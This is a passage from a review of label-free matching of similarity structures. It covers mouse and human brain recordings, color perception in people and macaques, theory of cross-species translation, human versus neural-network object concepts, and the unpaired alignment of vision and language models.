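The failure in the hippocampus is unsurprising, because the labeled correlation there was also close to zero. The thalamus is harder to explain, because its matrices correlated at about 0.4 and it sends strong input to the primary visual cortex, where nearly every scene was matched to its counterpart. Takeda and colleagues say they don't know why the structure becomes more consistent between animals on the way to the cortex.

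The researchers also matched different areas with each other. VISam in one pseudo-mouse matched VISal in the other on 89.4% of the scenes, with a labeled correlation of 0.77. Primary visual cortex matched no other area on more than about 3% of the scenes. Its correlation with VISl was 0.53, but the matching rate was only 2.2%, and the researchers conclude that the two structures are too dissimilar to align. However, a correlation of 0.53 over 6,903 pairs of scenes means that the structures are partly similar. The low matching rate shows only that the search couldn't use that similarity to identify single scenes.

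### People

The human data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at thousands of color photographs in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. All eight saw the same 515 photographs three times each. The researchers again divided the participants at random into two groups, this time of four people each, and repeated the matching for 10 such divisions.

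They also counted how often a photograph and its match belonged to the same one of 80 categories, such as elephants. The chance level for this measure is high because some categories contain far more photographs than others.

| Area | Same photograph | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | 21% | 37% |
| V2 | 20% | 38% |
| V3 | 7.2% | 29% |
| Posterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 41% |
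| Anterior ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 42% |
| Occipital place area | 4.8% | 30% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 6.2% | 34% |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 20% |
| Medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 20% |
| Chance level | 0.2% | 18.7% |

V1 did best on exact matches and the ventral temporal cortex did best on categories. The difference is clearer among the mismatched photographs. In V1, about a fifth of them were paired with a photograph from the right category, hardly more than chance, compared with about a third in the ventral temporal cortex. This suggests that matches in V1 depended on visual details that have little to do with what the photographs show, while responses in the ventral temporal cortex were organized partly by content.

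Retrosplenial cortex and the medial temporal lobe did not match significantly better than chance, although retrosplenial cortex had a moderate labeled correlation. Between different areas, exact matches were only slightly more common than expected by chance. The labeled correlations showed a clearer pattern there, with high values among V1, V2 and V3 and among the ventral temporal and place areas, but low values between these two groups.

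The human rates are much lower than the mouse rates, but this doesn't mean that people differ more than mice do. Takeda and colleagues point to the less direct recording method and the smaller groups. People also saw each photograph 3 times instead of 50, and each photograph had 514 possible wrong matches instead of 117.

### Two people instead of two groups

Takeda and colleagues also tried to match single individuals, but the results were statistically unreliable for both species. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) succeeds in matching individual people, using scans from the same dataset but first training an encoder for each person. The encoder turns scans into embeddings and is trained to place two scans of that person looking at the same photograph close together. This discards much of what varies from one showing to the next.

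The training requires knowing which of a person's own scans belong to the same photograph, but not which photograph in one person's data corresponds to which in another's. The researchers then looked for an orthogonal map between each two people's embeddings, without using any matched examples across people. These maps could translate one person's embedding into another's. Combining them into one shared space, so that mapping from person A to B to C gives the same result as mapping from A to C directly, made it easier still to find the matching responses in another person's data.

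The earlier failure with individuals therefore doesn't show that their brains arrange scenes differently. This result also bears more directly on Locke's question than any match between groups does, because each person has a separate embedding. But the result concerns photographs, which differ in many ways, and a match for whole scenes doesn't establish whether two people's states for red and green correspond.

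### Predicting color from other people's brains

In *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, Bannert and Bartels (2025) used a model trained only on other people's brain activity to predict which color a person was looking at. News reports presented the result as evidence that people see the same red. The method differs from label-free matching in almost every step.

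*Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which fifteen people lay in an fMRI scanner and watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their field of view. This showed which part of each person's visual cortex responds to which location. The researchers then used these scans and a technique called shared response modeling to convert activity in one brain into the corresponding activity in another. In separate scans, the same people saw expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. The researchers trained a classifier on some participants' ring scans, labeled by color, and tested it on another participant's.

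The classifier identified the color the new person was seeing significantly more often than chance. This worked because color preferences in the brain vary with location in the visual field. In some areas, for example, the parts that process the center of gaze respond more strongly to yellow, while the parts that process the periphery respond more to red or green. According to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (2025), these maps differ between brain areas but are consistent across people.

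The procedure uses two kinds of outside knowledge. The classifier learned from scans labeled by color, and the spatial alignment relied on everyone having seen the same checkerboard in the same places. Only the new person's color responses were unlabeled. The classifier tested whether red activates the same places in different brains, rather than comparing relations among colors. Shepard's approach avoids such direct comparisons of states. Label-free matching would have had little information to use here, since three colors have only three distances among them.

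Spatial alignment does add information that distances lack. Suppose one person's cortex responded to red exactly as other people's cortex responds to green, and vice versa, while all the distances stayed the same. No similarity matrix could reveal the swap, but the classifier would label this person's red as "green". It might therefore detect a pseudonormal person, if the color maps depend on the wiring behind the cones. The study was unlikely to include such a person, because at the estimated rate of 14 in 10,000 men, even a sample of 15 men would have only about a 2% chance of containing one.

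The colors did not include blue. Technology Networks notes that fMRI measures activity over millimeters of tissue, so it may miss finer differences in how neurons respond to color. Bartels told *Science News* that the findings can't answer how it feels to see red (Sanders, *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*).

### How monkeys confuse colors

Macaques have cones and visual areas much like ours but no color words, which makes them a good test of what language adds to color perception. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) had four macaques complete 209,456 trials of a matching task. In each trial, a monkey saw one of 64 hues, waited less than a second, then chose among four colored discs by looking at one. It was rewarded only for picking the identical hue. Its mistakes indicate which hues it found similar.

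The monkeys mostly confused hues that lie close together on the hue circle, as people do, and the researchers conclude that color ordering may be innate. They then looked for color categories. If teal is the center of a category, a monkey should mistake a nearby blue for teal more often than it mistakes teal for that blue. Mistakes can also be more common around teal because the 64 hues look more alike there than the standard color space implies, but those mistakes should be equally common in both directions.

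The monkeys' choices leaned toward two hues, a peach and a teal, but mistakes were about equally common in both directions. A model with uneven spacing fitted the pooled data better than one with categories. In human data from an earlier experiment, choices leaned toward pink, orange, green and blue, and categories explained them better than uneven spacing alone. Garside and colleagues infer that monkeys have no color categories in common and that people probably need language or some other cognitive ability to agree on theirs.

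One monkey seemed to have a private category for pea green, so the task can detect categories in an animal that has them. This evidence is weaker than the group result because it comes from one part of one monkey's data. That monkey also had a small lesion in its primary visual cortex, although the researchers showed it the colors in the unaffected part of its visual field.

Categories could disrupt a match between monkeys and people even if both order the hues alike. An earlier experiment found a boundary between blue and green in people but not in baboons. Suppose such a boundary makes green and blue look more different to people, and everything else is the same in both species. With invented values for four hues around a circle, the dissimilarities might be:

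| Pair | Monkey | Human | Human, with red and green exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yellow–green | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Green–blue | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| Blue–red | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Red–green | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Yellow–blue | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The labeled correlation is 0.97, but the correct pairing has a squared error of 9. Exchanging red and green reduces the error to 5 because it aligns the monkey's largest gap between neighboring hues with the human's. Shifting every hue one step around the circle also gives 5. Label-free matching would therefore find an inversion between the species where there is only a category boundary.

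The danger is greatest for stimuli like Garside and colleagues' 64 hues, which all had the same lightness and saturation. If the hues were perfectly evenly spaced, they would have 128 automorphisms, so the match depends on small departures from even spacing. Adding browns, pinks and grays would help. A confusion experiment would also need to make the distances between very different colors easier to measure, since monkeys rarely confuse such colors, and when they do, it may be from a lapse of attention.

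### From one species to another

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have matched items between two species without labels. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*, the guide to the method, lists comparison across species among its motivations, but the published matches of brain activity are all within a single species. *Neural Representational Consistency Emerges from Probabilistic Neural-Behavioral Representation Alignment* reports findings "across cortices and species", meaning that representations were consistent among monkeys and, separately, among mice.

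Other studies compare species, but with labels or with simulated senses. Conwell (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, analyzed the neural responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs. Vision and language models predicted these responses in markedly similar patterns in both species. Valenta, Bornbusch and colleagues (2021), in *In the eye of the beholder*, asked 786 people to name the colors of 67 wild fruits and calculated how different the fruits would look to a bird and to a dog. Fruits that people called red and green formed distinct groups in simulated bird vision but not in simulated dog vision, because dogs have only two types of cones. A human–dog match for color would therefore probably fail for the same reason as the match between people with typical color vision and color-blind people.

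*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when matching across species could work in principle, such as translating sperm whale calls into English without any known translations. It assumes that a set of candidate translators includes a correct one, which never gives two different messages the same translation. It also assumes a "prior", a measure of how plausible any English text is as a translation. A language model trained partly on text about whales might supply this prior. The method picks the candidate whose translations are most plausible overall. It doesn't require whales and people to discuss the same topics, or whale messages to have any particular grammar.

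One of their two models of language resembles label-free matching. Each language describes a network of things connected by relations, such as which animal eats which, and a translator pairs the things. If only one animal eats its own kind in each language, those two probably correspond, and their prey can be identified next. With at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated messages is at most on the order of

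log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*),

where *r* and *n* are the numbers of things in the whale and English networks, *d* is the average number of relations per thing, *m* is the number of recorded messages, and α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 to 1.

More recordings shrink only the right-hand term. The left-hand term remains even with unlimited data, because a network can have parts with the same shape, which can't be distinguished by their relations. Richer languages have fewer such ambiguities. If the agreement halves, keeping the same bound takes four times as many relations per thing and messages overall.

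The other model assumes no structure, only that some texts are nonsense in both languages. A wrong translator will eventually produce nonsense, which rules it out. If a fraction α of texts is nonsense and a translator gets a share δ of messages wrong, each new message rules it out with a probability of about αδ. If there are *N* such translators, about *N* exp(−αδ*m*) remain after *m* different messages. With a million translators that are each wrong 5% of the time, and a tenth of texts nonsense, about 2,800 messages would leave fewer than one. But if the animals have only 500 different messages, roughly 82,000 wrong translators remain however long researchers listen. Simple communication systems may therefore be impossible to translate this way, while complex ones need less common ground.

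Goldwasser and colleagues tested these predictions only on artificial languages, including networks of up to 10 things. They also assume that the best candidate can be found, which may take an impractical amount of computation. The theory implies that natural scenes are a better choice than evenly spaced hues for a first match between species, because each scene can have its own pattern of relations to the others. Conwell's recordings include people and macaques who saw the same 1,000 scenes, so researchers could hide the pairing between the two sets of responses, try to recover it, and check the result.

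## Object concepts in people and in networks

Like natural scenes, object concepts such as "dog" or "violin" can each have their own pattern of relations to the others. Researchers can derive the similarity structure of these concepts from text, pictures and sound as well as from people. But many objects have close neighbors with almost the same relations to everything else, as apples and pears do.

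### Signatures in text, images and sound

Roads and Love built three conceptual systems from separate sources. The text system was an existing embedding of words from a collection of web pages containing 840 billion words and word fragments. The image system used about 9 million photographs, each with a list of the objects in it, and the audio system used about 2 million ten-second clips, each with a list of the sounds in it. In all three systems, the same algorithm placed the concepts according to how often they occurred together.

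More accurate mappings between text and images tended to have a higher alignment correlation (the rank correlation between the two similarity matrices under a given mapping), and this tendency grew with the number of concepts:

| Concepts | Correlation between a mapping's accuracy and its alignment correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Each added concept provides one more distance for identifying every other concept. When all the concepts shared by two systems were included, the figure was 0.99 for text and images, and 0.92 when either was matched with audio.

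Roads and Love use the term "misleading mapping" for an incorrect mapping that scores higher than the correct one. Such mappings arise where the systems differ. For example, "orange" in text is also the name of a color, which may pull it toward "red" and away from the other fruits, while a photograph of an orange doesn't have this double meaning.

Alignment strength measures how common misleading mappings are. It is 1 if no incorrect mapping is misleading and 0 if all of them are. For text and images it averaged 0.50 with 10 concepts and 0.945 with 59. Even at 0.945, a flawless search won't always find the correct mapping, because a single misleading mapping is enough to outscore it. The highest-scoring mapping will probably be mostly right, though, since mappings with few errors tend to score highest.

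Adding the audio system raised alignment strength from 0.50 to 0.61 with 10 concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 with 59. The score for three systems is the average over the three pairs. An oddity of the text system affects its match with images and with audio, but not the match between images and audio, so a wrong mapping is less likely to score well overall. Extra systems also reduced the effect of noise. When Roads and Love added noise to the image system, alignment strength fell from about 0.99 to 0.85, and using five embeddings raised it to about 0.95.

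The image system records which named things appear in the same photograph, with names supplied by people or machines, and contains no information about what those things look like. Its agreement with the text system is therefore less surprising, because both already use the same words to divide the world into concepts. Roads and Love also tested a system based on pixels, using a network trained on unlabeled images and one randomly chosen picture per concept. This system's alignment strength with text was still relatively high, which is better evidence that the structure comes from the objects themselves.

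### Apples for pears

Some mapping errors barely affect the alignment correlation. Roads and Love started with the correct mapping of a set of birds, fruits and musical instruments and swapped two items at a time. Swapping two members of the same group, such as an apple and a pear, lowered the correlation by only 0.16% on average. Swapping members of different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%, about eight times as much.

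The Gromov-Wasserstein cost shows the reason. If we start from the correct pairing and exchange the partners of items *i* and *j*, the cost rises in proportion to

Σ [*D*(*i*, *k*) − *D*(*j*, *k*)] [*D*′(*i*, *k*) − *D*′(*j*, *k*)],

where the sum runs over all other items *k*. This is the formula for the nearly symmetrical grays, extended to any number of items. If *i* is an apple and *j* a pear, both are about equally far from violins, trucks and dogs, so nearly every bracket is close to zero. Only a few items, perhaps other fruits, help to tell them apart. For a pear and a violin, most of the brackets are large.

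If a network's states for apple and pear really were exchanged, the exchange would affect only 3,704 of the 1.7 million pairs among 1,854 objects, or about 0.2%, and would change most of those very little. RSA would give almost the same score. Label-free matching would match apple with pear, but only if both matrices captured these small differences accurately enough. With ordinary noise, it might well match them even if nothing had been exchanged. So a plan that confuses near neighbors is poor evidence of a hidden divergence, and a labeled score such as RSA's can't rule one out.

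### Names that children could infer

People rarely have to match two whole systems from scratch, because they already know some names. Aho, Roads and Love (2023), in *Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts*, simulated learners who know a few words and use them to infer others. A child who knows "car", "apple" and "banana" might hear "truck" in the same sort of sentences as "car" and see trucks in the same places as cars. The child could then work out what "truck" means without ever hearing the word while looking at a truck. This would help because 60 to 70% of concrete nouns in speech to children don't refer to anything present at the time.

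The simulated learners acquired concepts month by month, from 17 at the age of 16 months to 83 at 24 months. Each month, they had to match two new words to two new objects. They compared the distances from the new items to the known ones in the text and image systems, and chose the pairing for which these distances correlated better. With only 21 known concepts, they were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Ramidi and Scharp's (2026) review, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accuracy rose to about 90% with 83 concepts.

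The known pairs are labels, so this task is much easier than label-free matching. Even one label can resolve an ambiguity that distances alone cannot. If three grays are evenly spaced, for example, knowing the partner of the darkest also identifies the partner of the lightest. The task was also easier because the learners had only two options, and two concepts drawn from a large set will rarely be as similar as an apple and a pear.

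Learners who acquired words in roughly the order that children do performed better than those who acquired random words. Roads and Love had already found that small sets of early words align better than random sets, with an alignment strength of 0.65 compared with 0.53. Aho and colleagues attribute this advantage to children's early concepts having many close neighbors. When they refitted an embedding from different starting points, short distances changed less than long ones. A nearby known concept is therefore a more reliable guide to a new concept's position than a distant one, even though close neighbors are hard to tell apart.

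These results show that the information is available, but not that children use it. Aho and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which adults aligned two systems without prompting, but as of their 2023 paper, nobody had tested the idea in children under controlled conditions. Their image system also used lists of objects in photographs that didn't come from children's surroundings.

### 27 networks and 1,854 objects

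Takahashi and colleagues compared people with vision networks, whereas the studies so far compared sources of data with one another. They used the THINGS dataset, which contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among pictures of 1,854 objects, and calculated the human matrix from an embedding fitted to these choices. They then showed the same pictures to 27 networks and calculated each network's matrix from the distances between activation patterns in its final layer.

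Three of the networks were untrained, and the other 24 had learned in one of four ways. Supervised networks learn to sort images into categories that people have defined. Self-supervised networks receive only images. Most of those in the study used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar activations for two altered versions of a picture, such as different crops. Masked autoencoders, another self-supervised type, learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture. A third group learned from images alone and then received supervised training. The rest were CLIP networks. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption end up with similar embeddings.

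| Training | Networks | Labeled correlation | Matching rate, plan with lowest distance | Matching rate, best of 500 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and captions (CLIP) | 8 | about 0.5 | about 20% for some | about 10% or more for most |
| Images and category labels | 6 | about 0.4 | about 10% for some | about 10% for most |
| Images alone, then labels | 5 | about 0.45 | about 10% for some | about 10% for most |
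| Images alone | 5 | about 0.4 | chance | at most 1.46% |

RSA, which uses the object labels, barely separates the types of training, whereas label-free matching separates them clearly. The masked autoencoder is an exception under RSA, with a correlation of only about 0.1 when trained on images alone and 0.25 after supervised training. In label-free matching, the paper's best example, a CLIP network, matched 486 of the 1,854 objects (26.2%) with themselves, when guessing would get one right. It mostly mismatched objects with similar ones. One of the contrastive networks matched no object correctly.

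Research on brains suggests one reason why RSA separates the networks so poorly. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that vision networks with very different designs share a set of dimensions. They could reduce a network to fewer than 10 of these with little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. If the same is true of similarity judgments, a few broad distinctions that almost every trained network learns would produce most of the labeled correlation. Matching a single object among 1,854 requires much finer distinctions.

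The contrast between 20% and chance may still exaggerate how different the networks are, because a small improvement in the structure can turn a failed match into a partly successful one. A correlation of 0.5 is modest, and even the best CLIP networks arrange many objects differently from people.

Takahashi and colleagues calculated category matching rates for 20 broad categories, such as animals, tools and vehicles. With the lowest-distance plans, the best CLIP networks reached about 50% and some supervised networks exceeded 40%. All the networks trained on images alone stayed at the chance level of about 15%.

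Yet the contrastive networks did form human-like categories. Clusters of each network's activations agreed with the human categories about as well as those of supervised networks did. A network could group the animals together and the tools together but place the groups at different distances from one another than people do. Label-free matching might then pair animals with food. The cluster comparison would not reveal this, because it uses the objects' labels and ignores the distances between groups.

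### Good plans that the distance doesn't identify

In the table's last two columns, only the matching rates for the lowest-distance plans come from a choice made without labels. With those plans, most networks trained with labels or captions did no better than chance, though a few did well. When the researchers used labels to choose the plans, most of these networks reached about 10%, and their category matches usually exceeded 40%. For many networks, then, the search found a fairly good plan, but a worse one had a lower distance, so someone without labels would have discarded the better plan.

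This could happen because the search missed the correct pairing, even though it fits best, or because an incorrect pairing fits better. Researchers could distinguish these cases by measuring the mismatch between the two structures under the correct pairing, which again requires labels. If that mismatch is lower than for every pairing the search found, the search failed. If it is higher, an incorrect pairing fits better, and improving the search would not help.

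Choosing by labels also helped the networks trained on images alone, though much less. The contrastive ones reached about 25% for categories. The best result for exact matches, 1.46%, came from SEER, a contrastive network trained on a billion images. That is 27 objects, while the best of 500 random one-to-one pairings would rarely get more than six right, so SEER seems to share a little of people's finer structure, though far less than the networks trained with labels or captions. Takahashi and colleagues, however, describe SEER's result as chance level.

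### Is language responsible?

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that fine-grained, human-like object representations depend critically on linguistic information. Their data include a good test of part of this claim. Some of the contrastive networks come in pairs with the same architecture and the same ImageNet training images, and one network in each pair was then also trained on ImageNet's category labels. With this added training, two networks rose from chance to about 10% in exact matches. Differences in images or architecture can't explain the increase, although the extra round of training might have contributed regardless of the labels.

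During supervised training, however, a network receives only the number of the correct category, which is not language in the usual sense. That number doesn't indicate that poodles are more like beagles than like trucks. The network learns which pictures people group together, and a person could teach an animal the same grouping with food rewards and no words. The paired networks therefore show that human categories improve the match, but showing that language does would require other evidence.

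The CLIP networks were trained with language, in the form of captions, but they also saw different images from the other networks, and usually far more of them. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for training data or architecture. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that training data and training objective both affected agreement with human judgments much more than architecture or model size did. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues) found that differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well networks predicted brain activity.

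The amount of data alone can't explain the pattern, however. SEER trained on a billion images and still did poorly. The three CLIP networks that Takahashi and colleagues single out trained on smaller datasets than others with the same architecture. One used only 12 million captioned images, while a network with the same design used OpenAI's much larger collection. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the lowest-distance plan is so unreliable, but they give no sign that more captioned images bring a closer match.

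In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a self-supervised method, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture, so that the two differed only in CLIP's use of captions. The networks classified general ImageNet categories about equally well (65.8% correct for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). CLIP did better on car models (74.7% versus 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% versus 43.0%), while DINO did slightly better on flowers. CLIP tended to represent two pictures as similar if they showed the same type of object or contained similar text, while DINO responded more to color and style.

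Captions can therefore help a network make finer distinctions even when the images are the same, which supports Takahashi and colleagues' explanation. But a network can sort cars correctly without arranging them as people do, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare their networks with human similarity judgments. Matching both networks with the THINGS judgments would test the explanation much more directly.

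The result may also depend on which self-supervised networks the researchers used. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) cites work in which large self-supervised networks did as well as language-supervised ones at supplying the visual input for a system that answers questions about pictures. It also reports that networks can learn word meanings from images without language supervision. But photographs contain signs, packages and book covers, so a network trained only on images may still encounter language. A newer self-supervised network might match people better than the networks in the study, but partly because it learned from written words.

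People who choose the odd one out among a hammer, a nail and a banana are likely to think about what the objects are for. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the task encourages people to judge by meaning more than appearance, and that this favors CLIP and supervised networks. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports that semantic dimensions dominated people's choices, whereas vision networks relied mainly on visual ones. If people had judged only shape and color, the self-supervised networks might have matched them better.

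Conceptual judgments also don't have to come from language. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three networks with the same architecture. Agreement with human judgments was lowest for the network trained on images alone, higher for the one trained with labels, and highest for CLIP. But they note that many relations found in language also exist outside it. For example, the words "hammer" and "hand" occur together in sentences, as the objects do in life, so CLIP could learn from captions what people learn by using a hammer.

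To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues studied 33 stroke patients and measured the condition of the nerve fibers that connect the visual cortex with the left angular gyrus, a language region. The more damaged this connection was, the worse CLIP explained the activity of a patient's visual cortex, and the better the network trained on images alone explained it. The networks were the same for every patient, so differences in training data can't account for this pattern. The result suggests that communication with the language system makes the activity of the human visual cortex more like CLIP's. However, the evidence is a correlation in a small group, and it concerns brain activity, so the similarity judgments in THINGS could depend on language to a different degree.

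Together, these studies make it likely that labels and captions help networks learn distinctions that people make. They don't show that language is necessary for such distinctions, or that it explains the whole gap between CLIP and the other networks.

### Soap, rocks and squishy toys

A failed match between a person and a network would be more informative if we knew how well a person's own judgments match across two tasks. Liao and colleagues tested this with materials. They trained an image generator on photographs of soaps, rocks and squishy toys, then used it to produce pictures of all three and of blends, such as an object halfway between a soap and a rock. Sixteen people arranged 72 of these pictures by similarity and described each one in writing.

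| Compared | Rank correlation | Matching rate | Pictures matched (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement and descriptions, group averages | 0.74 | 12.5% | 9 |
| Arrangement and descriptions, single people | 0.09 to 0.53 | 1.4% to 6.9% | 1 to 5 |
| Group arrangement and OpenCLIP | 0.68 | 15.3% | 11 |

The group averages agreed well on the broad types, but only nine pictures matched exactly. Most mismatches were between pictures that looked alike, such as two soaps, and the blends did worse than the pure materials. Individuals' matches are hard to distinguish from luck. If all 16 people's pairings were random, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one person got five or more right.

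A person's own descriptions of pictures usually can't recover how that person arranges them. Words leave out much of what people see, and noise in both tasks adds to the mismatch. Part of the loss could also come from the language model that converted the descriptions into numbers, though a richer one improved the match only slightly. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the person has two incompatible ways of seeing an object such as soap. Similarly, when a network matches people poorly, the two tasks may be measuring different things.

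Much of the agreement that did exist depended on the names of the materials. When Liao and colleagues removed these names from the descriptions, the group correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.50. People's descriptions also resembled one another more than their arrangements did. One person's matrix correlated with the average of the others at a mean of 0.57 for descriptions and 0.41 for arrangements. This could mean that people use similar words for materials they see somewhat differently, or equally that arranging pictures on a screen is a noisier task than describing them.

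OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on more than 2 billion English captions, matched the arrangement on 11 pictures, only two more than people's own descriptions did, so the difference means little. Using labeled comparisons, Liao and colleagues found that OpenCLIP agreed with individuals slightly better than DINO did (0.35 versus 0.29). Captions thus seem to help even when the task is about visible materials, although OpenCLIP also had more training data.

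### Concepts in language models

Language models offer another way to learn how much of people's object judgments depends on vision. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2024) had two models make odd-one-out choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects. ChatGPT-3.5 worked from text, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also accepts images. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the study used 4.7 million judgments and fitted a 66-dimensional embedding for each model and for people. The models' embeddings agreed strongly with the human one and with activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. Many of their dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals or has a fine-grained pattern.

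As with GPT-4's color ratings, the models' choices could come from knowledge of what people would say. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examines internal representations instead. Language models had to infer a concept from context, and the representations they formed converged on a shared structure. This structure depended little on the particular context, predicted human judgments and closely matched patterns of brain activity.

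If training on text alone produces a structure that predicts human judgments, much of what those judgments measure must also be available in text. This makes CLIP's advantage on the THINGS task less surprising. It also makes a match with human judgments weaker evidence of shared visual representations, because a system can do well on such judgments without any visual input.

Overall agreement on concepts can hide a consistent difference in one area. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using ratings of each word on many separate features. One of the human datasets came from 829 people. The models matched people well on features such as emotion but less well on those involving the senses or bodily movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual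 Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and linked its gains to training on images. The improvement seemed to extend to related features such as touch.

A similarity matrix combines all these features into one number per pair of objects. Two systems might both place a rose close to a tulip and far from a hammer because both represent roses and tulips as flowers that people give as presents. Those numbers would reveal little about whether either system represents the smell of a rose. To test for such a gap, researchers could ask for similarity in smell or touch alone, and choose objects whose smell or feel can't be inferred from their category.

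## Vision and language networks matched without paired data

A vision network trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text share no inputs, but both learn from records of the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that such networks converge on a shared representation as they grow and train on more data. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the objects we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, a vision network should arrange pictures of dogs, wolves and trucks much as a language model arranges descriptions of them, even though neither was trained to match the other.

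According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), Huh and colleagues tested this with labels, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed its ten nearest neighbors in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model, then calculated the share of items on both lists. This overlap was higher for more capable language models, but it was small. Koepke and colleagues measured 0.135 for one pair of networks, so the two lists had between one and two items in common on average, compared with about 0.1 items by chance.

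Successfully matching pictures to captions without paired data is stronger evidence of convergence than a good labeled score. A labeled score counts as evidence if the true pairing does better than random pairings, which requires only a little shared structure. A label-free match succeeds only if the true pairing also fits better than nearly correct pairings, such as those that swap a few similar items.

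### From classes to single pictures

*It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), an earlier paper led by Dominik Schnaus, matched whole classes. For each class, such as airplanes, the researchers averaged a vision network's states for all the pictures and separately averaged a language model's states for texts naming the class. They then matched the two sets of averages by comparing the pairwise similarities within each set. Averaging removes most of the variation between pictures, and ten classes allow only about 3.6 million pairings, but someone has to sort the pictures into classes first.

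In October 2026, Schnaus and colleagues introduced GeoWarP, a method that doesn't use classes. It first matches clusters of embeddings, then refines one orthogonal map between the two spaces. They tested it on every pairing of seven vision networks with three language models. In the main experiment, they randomly split about 83,000 captioned photographs from the MS COCO collection into halves, using only the pictures from one half and the captions from the other. No picture's own caption was among the texts, so the method couldn't succeed by finding hidden pairs.

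Each map was tested on 40,504 new pictures. The score, FOSCTTM ("fraction of samples closer than the true match"), is the average share of other captions that lie closer to a picture than its own caption does. Lower scores are better, and a random map scores 0.5. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, and did better on 17 of the 21 combinations.

A score of 0.154 means that an average of about 6,200 wrong captions lie closer to a picture than the right one. CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scores 0.0006, or about 24 wrong captions. Exact matches are possible without paired data when the two structures are similar enough. When Schnaus and colleagues matched text encoders with one another, GeoWarP usually ranked the right passage first among 8,192. Mini-vec2vec was almost as good, with an average of 0.0003, while vec2vec averaged 0.41.

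The maps also worked for zero-shot classification, meaning that they could sort pictures into classes without any training on those classes. The researchers mapped each picture into the language model's space and looked for the nearest class names:

| Picture set | Correct if the true class is | Average accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the first choice | 47.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | among the first five | 30.1% | 5% |
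| ImageNet-100 | among the first five | 26.5% | 5% |

With the networks from the 2025 paper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 37.3% to 69.1%, although the older method had worked directly on the CIFAR-10 classes. The pictures and texts didn't have to come from the same collection. With COCO photographs and paragraphs describing other scenes, the average FOSCTTM was 0.236, and most combinations of networks did about as well as before.

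### What a coarse match recovers

Schnaus and colleagues describe these matches as coarse. To find where the shared structure lies, they sorted the items into clusters and compared a labeled score for the arrangement of the cluster centers with one for the arrangement of items within a cluster. The networks consistently agreed more on the centers. Items at intermediate distances also contributed most to the agreement, while the exact arrangement of very close neighbors added little. Two networks might thus agree that a kitchen is more like a dining room than a ski slope, but not on which two kitchens are most alike.

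To see what such an unpaired map preserves, the researchers trained an image generator to draw pictures from a vision network's states, then gave it captions that the map had translated into that network's space. The pictures usually showed the right kind of object and scene but often lacked details. A separate program then used each picture to answer questions about its caption. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 84% for real photographs and 27% for pictures made with an arbitrary map.

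Matching without paired data can swap even large groups. In one biological test, the researchers matched measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility taken from the same cells, which belonged to four cell lines. In the run they display, the map separated all four lines but swapped two of them. Because both measurements came from the same cells, this swap was an error, but without labels it would look just like an inversion.

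### What makes networks easier to match

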